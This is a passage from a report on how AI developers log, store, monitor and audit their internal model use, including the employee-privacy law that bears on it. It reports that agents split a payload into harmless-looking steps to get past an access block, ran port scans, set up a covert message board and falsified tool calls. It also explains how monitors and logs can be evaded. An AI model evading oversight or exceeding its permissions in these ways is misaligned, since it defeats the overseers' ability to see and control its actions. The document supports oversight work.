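The capacity of a developer's computing hardware limits how many tokens its models can produce, and this limit can be compared with the log. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips for internal inference, and each can produce 1,000 tokens a second. Together, the chips can produce at most 86.4 billion tokens a day. If the log for one day contains 60 billion, the other 26.4 billion are either idle capacity or unlogged use, and the log cannot show which.

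Utilisation data can help to decide, because it shows how much of the day the chips were working.

| Time the chips were busy | Expected output | Unexplained by the log |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60.5 billion tokens | 0.5 billion |
| 85% | 73.4 billion tokens | 13.4 billion |
| 100% | 86.4 billion tokens | 26.4 billion |

If the chips were busy 70 percent of the time, idle time explains almost the whole gap, but if they were busy all the time, the inspector should ask what they were doing. The gap may still have an innocent explanation, because the assumed speed could be too high. Long prompts or a larger model might slow each chip to 700 tokens a second, and 1,000 chips working all day at that speed would produce 60.5 billion tokens. She therefore needs to measure the speed on jobs like the ones in the log, and to subtract any training or testing that ran on the same chips.

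*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the same kind of accounting for training and warns of a similar error. A developer might declare a training run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because the chips repeated some calculations to save memory. A dishonest developer could also use this technical explanation to excuse a 50 percent difference.

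Like the chip-hour accounts for June, this method misses small jobs. If the expected output is uncertain by 5 percent, 4.3 billion tokens a day could go unnoticed, enough for more than 4,000 agent sessions of a million output tokens each. A developer could also fill the gap with invented transcripts. An inspector could catch this by choosing transcripts at random and checking whether the named weights would have produced them.

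The utilisation data must come from something the developer cannot easily alter, such as a power meter outside the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. This matters less here, because the inspector first needs to establish whether the chips were working or idle, and can then look for training if they were working. Kimpson and colleagues' method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

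A monitor can also compare the chips' electrical behaviour with that of the work the developer has declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) shows that this can fail if even a little hidden training gets into the reference data. The monitor then treats training as declared work, so it misses later training and gives no sign of the fault. To prevent this, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests letting an inspector temporarily examine the code while she takes the reference readings.

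### Using metadata to find missing text

Inspectors can find much smaller gaps with metadata about individual requests than with daily totals, which is a good reason to keep this metadata even at a company that stores every transcript. If the gateway gives each request a serial number, an inspector can check whether the content log has a text for every number. If it doesn't, something is missing. The inspector can also look for texts that have no number, which would mean that someone bypassed the gateway or invented the text.

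She can also compare the length of the stored text with the gateway's token count. The gateway counted 3,100 tokens for the request that account u117 made to Heron on 9 June. If the stored prompt and reply come to only 2,400, then 700 are missing. These may be the model's written reasoning, which some developers discard. A separate count of reasoning tokens would settle this. A program can do the counting inside the company, so nobody has to read the text.

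These comparisons work best when different systems write the two records. A researcher who ran Heron directly from its weights would leave no serial number or transcript, because both depend on the gateway. The job scheduler would still have an entry for the chips, and if the researcher avoided the scheduler too, the power meter would still register the work. The data-centre monitor in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) could add another record, because the developer would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashed traffic. The monitor would capture a request an engineer sent from her office, but not a call from one agent to another inside the building.

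Metadata can also help an inspector distinguish routine deletion from a suspicious gap. Suppose the company deletes transcripts after 90 days but keeps the serial numbers, token counts and hashes for two years. An inspector who arrives in December will find no text from June, as the policy requires. If a transcript from November is also missing, its serial number will show that it once existed. If someone has replaced a transcript with harmless text of the same length, the token count will match but the hash will not.

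## What it costs to store and read the records

Storing serial numbers, hashes and full transcripts costs a developer little compared with running the models. Reading the transcripts costs far more than storing them.

### The storage bill

Suppose a developer's staff and agents process one trillion tokens a day. At four characters a token and one byte a character, the text comes to 4 terabytes (TB) a day, or 1,460 TB a year. If the average request contains 10,000 tokens, they make 100 million requests a day. At 500 bytes per request, the metadata comes to 50 gigabytes (GB) a day, one eightieth the size of the text.

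*I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) reports that Google's internal AI developer tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day by 19 May, up from half a trillion in March. The figure is useful because it describes one developer's own use, but it comes from a product launch and leaves out any internal use beyond those tools. It also doesn't show how much of the total is the same text processed again.

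The table shows the cost of storing both volumes at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, roughly what large cloud companies have charged for data that customers can open immediately. It also assumes that volume stays constant for a year.

| Tokens a day | Record | Added per day | Held after a year | Monthly bill by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion (assumed) | Text | 4 TB | 1,460 TB | $29,200 |
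| 1 trillion (assumed) | Metadata | 50 GB | 18 TB | $365 |
| 3 trillion (Google) | Text | 12 TB | 4,380 TB | $87,600 |
| 3 trillion (Google) | Metadata | 150 GB | 55 TB | $1,095 |

Backup copies, a search index and staff might multiply these bills by ten. Google would then pay about $10.5 million a year for the text, compared with the $180 billion to $190 billion it expects to spend on infrastructure and other capital investment in 2026. Processing tokens also costs far more than storing them. Pichai claims that companies using about a trillion tokens a day could save over $1 billion a year by moving 80 percent of their work to a cheaper Google model. If so, they are paying more than $1 billion a year for tokens whose text would cost about $350,000 a year to store. His claim is part of a sales pitch, but processing would still cost far more than storage even if the savings were much smaller.

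Anthropic's volume is harder to estimate. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly personnel costs, excluding stock, in April 2026. Those costs were about $200 million a month in a later quarter, based on figures in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Fortune (2026) gives a price of $5 per million tokens for the cheapest version of Claude Opus 4.6. If April's personnel costs were similar and every token cost that much, Anthropic used at least 40 trillion tokens that month, or 1.3 trillion a day. Output tokens cost more and repeated input usually costs less, so the estimate could be several times too high or too low.

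Fortune reports that Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Much of this was not internal use as this report defines it, because Meta's engineers relied heavily on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Clubic's *Chez Meta, les employés préféraient l'IA d'un concurrent*. Some employees also left agents running for hours to climb an internal ranking of token use. A company that rewards token use will fill its logs with unneeded sessions that it then has to store and monitor.

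Fortune reports that OpenAI's heaviest user went through 210 billion tokens in one week in March, or 840 GB at four bytes per token. But in Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive puts the company's top user at about 100 billion tokens a month. Perhaps the week in March was exceptional, or the two counts treat repeated text differently.

### Repeated text in agent sessions

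Most of an agent's tokens can be repeats, since the scaffold resends the transcript at every step. Take a session of 100 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens. The first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 100,000. A log that stores every request in full contains

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens

Only 100,000 of these tokens are new. The full log takes up 20.2 megabytes (MB), and the new text takes up 0.4 MB. In a session of T steps, the log holds an average of (T + 1)/2 copies of each token, so longer sessions produce more duplication. At 400 steps the average would be about 200 copies, unless the scaffold had summarised earlier steps to stay within the model's input limit.

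A single agent running full-time uses about 700 million tokens a week, according to an estimate by Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, in Deccan Herald's *Tokenmaxxing*. Storing all of that text takes about 2.8 GB. If only one token in 50 is new, the new text takes up about 56 MB. Agents can also start subagents to handle parts of a task, and each subagent adds its own requests to the log.

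Deduplication removes the copies without losing information. The logging system stores each message once, under its hash, and records each request as the hash of the previous request plus the hash of the new message. At 32 bytes per hash, these references take up only 6.4 kilobytes for the 100-step session. The system can also share text between sessions, storing a system prompt once even if 10,000 sessions use it. When the company deletes old sessions, it has to keep any shared text until the last session that uses it expires.

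The software must compare the text itself, because the history can change between requests. A design that stored only the newest message in each request would miss these changes. If the scaffold summarised the early steps or, as in the *Hearsay* experiments, rewrote one of the model's replies, the log would contain a conversation that the model never received. With hashing, a rewritten message gets a new hash, and the log keeps both versions.

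If all of Google's internal sessions resembled the 100-step example, its three trillion tokens a day would include about 59 billion new ones, or 238 GB of text. Each step would add 4,000 bytes of new text and 500 bytes of metadata, so the metadata would be one eighth the size of the text instead of one eightieth. A year of the new text would take up 87 TB and cost about $1,700 a month to store, so storage cost is a poor reason to keep only metadata.

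Images could take up far more space than text. Suppose an agent that uses a web browser takes a screenshot at each of 100 steps, and each image file is 1 MB. The screenshots take up 100 MB, 250 times as much as the session's new text. A company could compress them, or keep only those that differ noticeably from the one before, but a small difference, such as a ticked box, may matter to an investigator.

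Tool outputs are a similar problem, because a tool may produce much more than the model sees. A test program might print 50 MB of results, of which the scaffold passes only the last 20 KB to the model. An investigator needs that excerpt to understand why the agent acted as it did, but may need the whole file to find out whether the tests passed. The company could keep the excerpt in the transcript and delete the full file sooner. For very large outputs, such as a new model checkpoint, logging a hash and the file's location makes more sense than storing a second copy.

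### Having a model read the transcripts

People could read only a small fraction of this text. Deccan Herald equates 10,000 tokens with about 7,500 words. At that rate, keeping up with 59 billion new tokens a day would take about 370,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. Dubois and colleagues call reading every transcript impractical for large datasets. They suggest reading some in full and, for others, only the start and end or about five turns on either side of a moment of interest.

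OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its internal coding agents, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends. It receives the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and their outputs. It assigns suspicious sessions a category and severity level and passes them to people for review.

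A monitor that reads a session once, after it ends, costs little compared with the agent. In the 100-step example, the agent processes 5.05 million tokens and the monitor reads 100,000, so monitoring adds about 2 percent, plus whatever reasoning the monitor writes. Reading 59 billion tokens a day at $5 per million would still cost about $108 million a year, roughly 5,000 times as much as storing them. A developer pays less than list price to run its own model and could use a smaller one, but even at a hundredth of this price, reading would cost about 50 times as much as storage.

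Checking each action before the agent takes it would cost even more. If the monitor reread the full history at every step, it would process as many tokens as the agent. The developer could save money by having the monitor read only the newest step, but it would then miss misconduct spread over several steps. Tarre describes an OpenAI agent that tried to get around an "Access is denied" error. The agent obscured suspicious content and built a payload in small pieces so that no single step looked obviously wrong, then switched to a permitted approach. A monitor reading one step at a time might well have approved every step.

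Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. That is about seven alerts a day, or one in every 20,000 sessions if the total was 20 million, and a small team could investigate them properly. No real session triggered the highest alert level, which is meant for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming.

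OpenAI cannot yet measure with confidence how often the monitor misses misconduct in ordinary work. The monitor flagged every session that employees had reported separately and found further cases, but employees tend to report what they notice, so these sessions were probably among the easier ones to catch. It also scored perfectly on a test in which agents tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI acknowledges the test was easier than real use in several respects. The lack of top-level alerts therefore suggests that there was no blatant misconduct, but it is weak evidence against misconduct that an agent concealed well.

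The monitor also misses less than 0.1 percent of traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups. A person or agent trying to avoid the monitor would presumably prefer those set-ups. If the same share of sessions is missed, that could be up to 20,000 of 20 million. The 0.1 percent figure applies only to standard internal use of coding agents, which may not include cybersecurity evaluations such as ExploitGym.

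### Reading a random sample

An inspector who doesn't trust the developer's monitor could read sessions at random. This works well for common violations and badly for rare ones. Suppose that 10 of 10 million sessions broke a rule and that she reads a fraction f of them. She misses any given violation with probability 1 − f, and all ten with probability of about (1 − f)¹⁰. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, she needs

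(1 − f)¹⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.259

That is about 2.6 million sessions. At ten minutes each, reading them would take more than 200 people a year.

| Violating sessions among 10 million | Sessions to read for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 million |
| 10 | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 |

These figures assume she recognises every violation she reads. If she recognised only 80 percent, she would need to read about 3.2 million sessions to catch one of ten.

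The agents on the ExploitGym message board would have been much easier to find. If OpenAI launched a total of 30,000 agents, the roughly 1,200 on the board made up 4 percent, and a random sample of 74 transcripts would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one of theirs. Someone who read a few dozen transcripts a day during such tests would probably have found the message board quickly.

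An inspector can use metadata to find rare violations with less reading. Suppose she selects all sessions that used a port scanner or changed the training pipeline, and that these 200,000 sessions include eight of the ten violations. She then needs to read only about 62,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Dubois and colleagues recommend such targeted sampling, for example of sessions with tool errors or successful runs with suspiciously few steps. But if she reads only selected sessions, she will miss the other two violations, and the violation rate she finds will not apply to the remaining sessions. She should therefore also read some sessions at random.

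Reading random sessions can also test a monitor, but only roughly. If reviewers read 3,000 random sessions that the monitor passed and find no violations, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of violations among such sessions is below about 0.1 percent. Among 20 million sessions, that still allows for up to about 20,000 missed violations. Planting known violations, as OpenAI's staff did, is a more efficient way to measure how many the monitor catches, though the planted cases may differ from what agents really do.

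### How long to keep the text

Keeping transcripts longer adds little to the storage bill. At 238 GB of new text a day, 30 days of transcripts take up about 7 TB and cost around $140 a month to store, while 15 months take up 109 TB and cost under $2,200 a month. Old transcripts also become a smaller share of the bill as use grows. Rai reports that the list-price value of Anthropic's internal use rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling about every month. If the amount of text grew at the same pace, September's text would roughly equal that of all the earlier months of the year combined, and deleting January's transcripts would save almost nothing. Employee privacy and the risk of theft are better reasons to delete transcripts early.

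Short retention limits, however, can delete records before anyone notices that something went wrong. An agent accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August, at least 44 days later. A 30-day limit would have deleted the transcript on 18 July, at least two weeks before anyone at the company knew to look for it. Only metadata, such as connection records, might have survived. A 90-day limit would have kept the transcript until 16 September.

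In the Hugging Face case, a 30-day limit might have done less harm, because the alert came sooner. The agents set up their message board on 8 July and OpenAI discovered the break-in around 19 July, so it would have had until 7 August to suspend deletion before losing the first messages. Transcripts of the 27 June port scanning would have expired on 27 July, about a week after the discovery. To save them, OpenAI would have had to realise by then that the two events were connected. If OpenAI had never suspended deletion, all the July transcripts would have been gone two weeks before Wijk and colleagues published their findings.

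A retention period therefore has to cover both the delay before discovery and the time it takes someone to order that the records be kept. Ninety days would have been enough for both of these incidents. They are weak evidence that 90 days is enough in general, because a company that deletes its transcripts after 90 days is unlikely to learn much about violations that take longer to surface.

The yearly audits that Illinois will require need text kept for longer than 90 days. If a developer keeps only 90 days of text, the auditor can read sessions only from the last quarter, and a developer that knows the audit date can behave well just for that quarter. Keeping text for fifteen months would cover the whole year and leave three months for the audit.

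A company that considers this too risky could keep only some transcripts for the full period, such as those of sessions that the monitor flagged. At 0.4 MB each, 1,000 of these would take up 0.4 GB. But investigators may most need the sessions that the monitor missed. Also keeping a random 1 percent of all sessions would preserve evidence of common violations, but could easily miss rare ones. If 10 sessions out of 10 million contained violations, the chance that the sample included any of them would be less than 10 percent.

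## What the logs reveal about employees

An employee who uses a model all day will probably ask it some questions unrelated to her work, and a content log stores those questions with her account name.

| What the employee typed | What a reader learns | What the metadata shows |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the cleanup script on the wrong folder, can I undo it?" | She deleted a colleague's results | A short request at 18:52 |
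| "Can these tablets make it hard to concentrate?" | She may be taking medication | A short request at 23:10 |
| "Help me answer a manager who takes credit for my work" | Her opinion of her manager | A ten-minute exchange |
| "Does this test report contradict our published safety framework?" | She may be preparing a complaint to a regulator | A long session with a 40,000-token input |

The company has a good reason to read the question about the script if results go missing, but not the one about the tablets. Both are in the same log, perhaps in the same session, so a reviewer has to read them to tell them apart. He may also wrongly assume that the tablets are hers, when they might be her father's. Employees lose some privacy even when the questions are about work. If engineers expect their managers to read about their mistakes, some will stop asking for help and try to repair the damage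 alone.

### Whistleblowers

Regulators depend largely on employees to report false statements about internal use. A content log can help enforce a company's safety rules, but it can also expose the employee who would report that the company broke them.

Suppose an evaluator on the Heron team believes the company skipped a test it had promised to run. She asks Heron to compare the safety framework with the test report, list the relevant decisions by date and draft a letter to the state. If she waits a week to send the letter, the company has the draft in its logs all that time. A manager who found it could prepare a defence, move her to another project or cut off her access to documents she still needs. Retaliation may be illegal, but she would find it hard to prove if she didn't know anyone had read the draft.

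Employers have used workplace communications against complainants before. In *Halford v. the United Kingdom* (1997), the country's highest-ranking policewoman had brought a sex-discrimination case after seven years without promotion. The European Court of Human Rights found a reasonable likelihood that the police had intercepted her office calls to gather material for their defence, according to its case summary *Surveillance at workplace* (2022).

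A company could also find the evaluator's draft by accident. Someone collecting evidence for a regulator behaves much like someone stealing secrets for a competitor, because both open many internal documents and copy passages from them. An automated insider-threat monitor, of the kind Anthropic plans to use, might flag her session and send it to the security team. If the company configured the monitor to ignore complaints, a thief could avoid detection by claiming to write one. Sending such alerts to someone outside the management chain, such as an internal auditor who reports to the board, would be safer.

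Metadata can also identify an employee who raises a concern anonymously. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who manage catastrophic risks an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. Even if the channel hides who sent a complaint, access records can still show who opened the documents it quotes. If only four people opened a quoted report that month, the developer can narrow the search to those four.

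An employee who knows about the logging may avoid Heron and paste the confidential report into a chatbot on her own phone. The company then has no record of what she did and loses control of the report.

Logs can also help whistleblowers. If the company keeps transcripts, a whistleblower can give the regulator a date and a session identifier instead of risking a breach of her confidentiality agreement by copying the text. A published fingerprint of the transcript would make it hard for the company to replace the text unnoticed. If the company keeps only metadata, she has to bring the text herself or ask the regulator to take her word for it. Deleting all logs therefore doesn't clearly make whistleblowers safer, and their safety depends more on who can read their sessions before they report.

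### What the choice of model reveals

Metadata would not include the wording of the four questions in the table, but it can still reveal their topics. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, studied routers, programs that read each request and send it to a cheap or an expensive model. Because the choice of model depends on the request's text, a record of that choice contains some information about the text.

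Metadata-only logs are common. Chen surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms and found that at least six can record the model, time and caller of each request without storing any content. Two of the six, OpenRouter and LiteLLM, do this by default. In an OpenRouter organisation, every member can see which models the other members used, when and at what cost. Finance staff and outside suppliers may also see such metadata, even if they would not be allowed to read prompts.

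Chen ran 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations through several routers. One router, RouteLLM, was set to send half of ordinary requests to the stronger model. It sent medical requests there 31 percentage points less often than ordinary requests of similar length. The gap was 19 points for harassment and self-harm, while sexual requests went to the stronger model 10 points more often. A series of routing decisions reveals more than a single decision, which reveals little because half of ordinary requests also go to the weaker model.

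Chen tried to separate users who asked medical questions at least a fifth of the time from users who never did, using only how many of their first 20 requests went to the stronger model. This gave an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.71, meaning that, given one random user from each group, the method ranks the frequent medical asker higher about 71 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Using only the length of the requests gave an AUC of 0.54.

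A router that sorts requests by subject scored 0.92, which is unsurprising because each of its decisions identifies the subject. Chen treats this as an upper estimate because the router's labels helped select the messages that a language model then classified as medical or non-medical.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Before the analysis, Chen set a target of 0.75 for RouteLLM, and the result fell short. The medical labels also failed their own quality check, so Chen calls all the medical results exploratory. The users were members of the public, not employees, and were identified by hashed internet addresses, so several people can appear as one user, or one person as several. Staff at an AI developer probably ask mostly about code, and few would devote a fifth of their requests to health. If an engineer chooses Heron herself, there is no routing decision to analyse.

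Scores with an AUC of 0.71 would also be a poor basis for accusing anyone. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 employees often ask about health, roughly the proportion in one of Chen's test groups, and that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the employer sets a threshold that flags 10 percent of the other 940, the list will contain 94 of them and about 19 of the 60, so about five out of six people on it would be there wrongly. At an AUC of 0.92, the list would contain about 46 of the 60, but two-thirds of the names would still be wrong, and an employer could harm people with either list.

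Hiding the individual decisions barely helps. For the same users, the number of requests sent to the stronger model scored 0.72, compared with 0.74 for the full sequence of decisions, so a bill that shows only this number still reveals most of the information. Chen also tried adjusting the router to treat medical and other requests alike. With perfect labels, this lowered the score to 0.60, but a lightweight classifier closed only half of the gap for individual requests. A developer worried about this leak would do better to let staff choose their model, or to keep the router's choices out of reports that managers can see.

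### Encrypted traffic

Topics can also leak from network traffic. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but not the size and timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether size and timing reveal the topic. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeated each version 100 times, and added 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic.

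The classifiers worked very well for most of the models. For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that an eavesdropper could catch 5 to 20 percent of the conversations on the target topic without any false alarms if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic.

This projection is fragile because even a classifier that made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true false-alarm rate as high as about one in 3,900, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, it would raise two or three false alarms in every 10,000 conversations, more than the number of correct alarms. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the research, also cautions that the estimates depend on the volume and variety of the data. The study covered only one sensitive topic.

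OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have introduced defences against an attack that uses metadata to infer the topics of encrypted chats, and there was no sign that anyone had used it outside the laboratory, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of a reply, and Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on its Azure service. However, *NetEcho* (2025) studied seven widely used set-ups and concluded that existing defences are ineffective. It reported an average success rate of 95 percent for an attack that reconstructs both prompts and replies.

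These results matter for what an AI developer stores, even though it has no need to eavesdrop on its own gateway. A log of each request's total tokens and duration does not contain the pattern that the classifiers used, but a log of the size and time of every piece of the reply would. So would a recording of network traffic that a security team kept for other purposes. A company that wants its metadata to be private should store the totals and discard the sizes and times of the individual pieces.

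### European law on flow and content

The distinction between metadata and content has a close parallel in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A Romanian company told an employee to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' enquiries, and banned personal use of its equipment. It recorded his messages for nine days, showed him a 45-page transcript of conversations with his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled 11 to 6 that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence.

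The judgment tells national courts to distinguish between monitoring the flow of communications and monitoring their content, which is more invasive and "requires weightier justification". They should also consider whether:

- the employer gave clear notice in advance
- the monitoring was limited in scope and time, and few people saw the results
- a less intrusive method would have achieved the same aim
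- the consequences for the employee were serious
- there were adequate safeguards

A ban on personal use does not remove the protection, because "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

Like data minimisation, the judgment allows content logs but requires a purpose for them. A developer could justify reading prompts to investigate a weakened data filter, but hardly to enforce an approval date. The Romanian courts had mentioned general dangers such as damage to computer systems and the loss of trade secrets. The Strasbourg court called these theoretical because nothing suggested that the employee had exposed the company to them. A developer that logs every prompt in case somebody attempts sabotage could face the same objection. It could cite the Hugging Face incident, but that is a better reason to log what agents do than what staff do.

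Metadata has legal protection too. In *Copland v. the United Kingdom* (2007), a college had monitored an employee's telephone, email and internet use without telling her. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, even though some of the data came from ordinary telephone bills. It found no violation in a 2022 Portuguese case, where an employer dismissed a man based on data from the GPS tracker in his company car. He had known about the tracker, and the national court had considered only the distances he drove. A developer that counts tokens for a stated purpose and tells its staff is in a similar position to the Portuguese employer. It would lose that defence if it later used the same records to find out who asks about health.

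The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both metadata and content logs whenever a company can link them to a person. It gives extra protection to health information, which a prompt may contain even if the company never wanted it. The European Commission has proposed an exemption for sensitive data that AI systems process incidentally. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, welcomes the aim but wants a clearer scope, according to the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting*. It is uncertain whether keeping a log for compliance would count as part of operating an AI system.

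The board also opposes treating a request for one's own data as abusive merely because the person wants it for another purpose. Its position would help an employee who needs her logs for a dispute over her dismissal.

Works councils, which represent employees within a company, can have a say before logging begins. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way, so a gateway that records only accounts and times would probably need agreement too. A council could accept metadata logs readily but demand strict limits on content logs. The requirement applies only where employees have elected a council, and a German workplace needs at least five eligible employees to have one, which could exclude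 a small research office.

### Weaker limits in the United States

Most of the largest AI developers are American, and American law leaves them much freer to monitor employees. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages, but it has exceptions for consent and some business uses. An employer can usually obtain consent through its computer policy. No general federal rule requires it to choose the least intrusive method.

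Some other laws add modest limits. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. California's privacy law lets employees of larger companies ask what personal information their employer holds. Federal labour law protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and may not cover an engineer who complains alone to a chatbot. An American developer can probably keep every prompt once it has told its staff about the monitoring, but it may need a works council's agreement to do the same for employees in Munich who use the same gateway.

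These rules all predate the recording of employees' conversations with models, and Ansari notes that the law on monitoring inference lags behind the technology. Regulators have begun to respond. Turkey's data-protection authority issued guidelines on generative and agentic AI in the workplace in the first half of 2026, according to Mondaq (2026).

### Safeguards in a team of twelve

The usual safeguards were designed for large organisations, where the person reading a record seldom knows the person who wrote it. If Heron's research team had twelve members, someone reading its records would probably know whoever wrote them.

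Notifying employees about content logging works about as well in a team of twelve as in a company of 5,000. The notice should state that the company stores the text, who can open it and for what reasons, because most people wouldn't learn this from a warning that the company "may monitor systems". Notice lets employees decide what to type, but it doesn't protect them after they have typed it.

Replacing account names with random codes protects employees least. If one researcher was on leave from 8 to 12 June, hers may be the only code without entries that week. Her colleagues might recognise her even sooner from the file names in her prompts. Chen did not release the tables from the routing study because of a similar problem. Random numbers had replaced the hashed addresses, but anyone could have used token counts and router scores to link a row to its original conversation.

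Pseudonyms hide employees' identities better from an outside inspector who doesn't know the team. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the people. The data remain personal for the company that holds the key linking pseudonyms to names. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board adopted guidelines on anonymisation that take this ruling into account, according to Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*.

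A rule that people may open transcripts only for cause protects employees more, if the company defines cause narrowly. The European Court of Human Rights accepted even covert filming of supermarket staff in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), because the employer reasonably suspected serious misconduct and had suffered losses. By that reasoning, a weakened data filter would justify opening the sessions in which a researcher changed it, but not browsing a year of that researcher's prompts.

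In a small team, the manager is often the person best able to judge whether there is cause to read a prompt, but the prompt may be about the manager. Someone outside the team should therefore decide, and preparing a complaint to a regulator should never count as cause. The rule also restricts only human readers. If a model scans every session, as OpenAI's monitor does for its coding agents, it has already processed the question about the tablets before anyone considers whether there is a reason to read it.

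Access rules can also be broken by accident. Chen's protocols for a study of privacy required conversation text to stay on one machine, but checks of the labels sent about 1,000 excerpts to the provider of an AI coding assistant. Chen discovered this in an audit and disclosed it. A busy engineer who asks an agent to debug the log database could make the same mistake.

Such failures are easier to find if the company records who opens a transcript, when and why. The record can also deter a curious manager if someone he doesn't supervise checks it. In a company with only two or three security staff, they may have to check each other. The evaluator has the strongest interest in the record, since it could show that her manager opened her draft the day before he moved her to another project. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the Court of Justice held that people can learn when and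 why an organisation consulted their data, but not usually which employee did so. A developer could go further and tell staff whenever someone has read their sessions, delaying the notice if an investigation is under way.

The developer could also keep the most personal questions out of the main log by offering a separate chatbot that has no access to code or internal tools, and storing only the metadata of its conversations. Employees could use it for questions like those about the tablets and the difficult manager, with little room for misuse. It would help the evaluator less, because she needs to work with internal documents. Letting staff mark individual Heron sessions as private would be riskier, because a researcher who was weakening the filter could mark those sessions private too.

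### Sessions without a human author

Much of the text in an agent's log comes from the agent and its tools. If a scheduler starts an agent every night to investigate failed jobs, the log may contain no messages from employees. The agent's commands and reasoning are not anyone's private correspondence, so the privacy argument against keeping them is much weaker. A developer could reasonably keep complete transcripts of these sessions and apply stricter rules to conversations between employees and models.

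Logs of agents' work can also reveal information about employees, because agents read what people write. A search of the company's chat system may copy a colleague's remark about her divorce into the transcript, even if she has never used the agent. Code repositories contain names and working hours. An agent might also write that employee u088 approves changes within a minute and is therefore the best person to ask. That comment is useful evidence about the review rule, but it is also an assessment of an employee.

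Sessions that a person starts are harder to sort because they mix the employee's words with the agent's. The company can separate the two later only if the log records the author of each message from the start. Even then, if the agent paraphrases the employee's instruction when it hands work to another agent, the log will list the agent as the author. Permissions protect some material more reliably, since an agent that cannot open personnel files or private messages will not copy them into its transcript.

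## How logs expose sensitive research and how access can be limited

A transcript of an agent repairing Heron's training code may reveal a great deal about how the company trains Heron, even though it reveals little about anyone's private life. The agent reads source code, runs experiments and writes down which ones worked. Together, the transcripts of a whole research team's sessions form a nearly complete record of the team's research.

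| Material | How it gets into a transcript | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | The agent explains why it changed the order of the training data | Months or years, until competitors find the method themselves |
| Unreleased results | An engineer pastes in a table of Heron's test scores | Usually until release |
| Credentials | A shell command prints an access key | Until someone replaces the key |
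| Security weaknesses | An agent finds a way out of its test environment | Until the company fixes the weakness |
| Hazardous biological or cyber material | An evaluator tests whether Heron will help with a dangerous procedure | Possibly decades for biology, often less for attack programs |

A company cannot take back a leaked working procedure for making a pathogen more dangerous, whereas it can replace a leaked key within minutes. It should therefore keep transcripts of biological tests apart from the main log and let fewer people read them, even if this makes them harder to search. Records of failed experiments are also worth stealing, because companies rarely publish their failures and a competitor that learns which methods didn't work can save months.

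The raw Hugging Face transcripts contain hazardous material. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents packaged and shared their technique for falsifying tool calls, and anyone with the full transcripts could presumably rebuild it.

### One archive or many

Anthropic wants centralised records partly to prevent the theft of its models, but the archive would itself be worth stealing. An intruder who wants to reconstruct a project from scattered records has to break into the gateway, the code repository and the job scheduler, then work out which entries belong together. In a central archive, the company has already linked those entries, and a thief could use the same search tool as an inspector to find every session about the data filter. The most valuable part of the archive may also fit on a memory card, since 200,000 sessions that changed the training pipeline or used a port scanner take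 up 80 GB at 0.4 MB of new text each.

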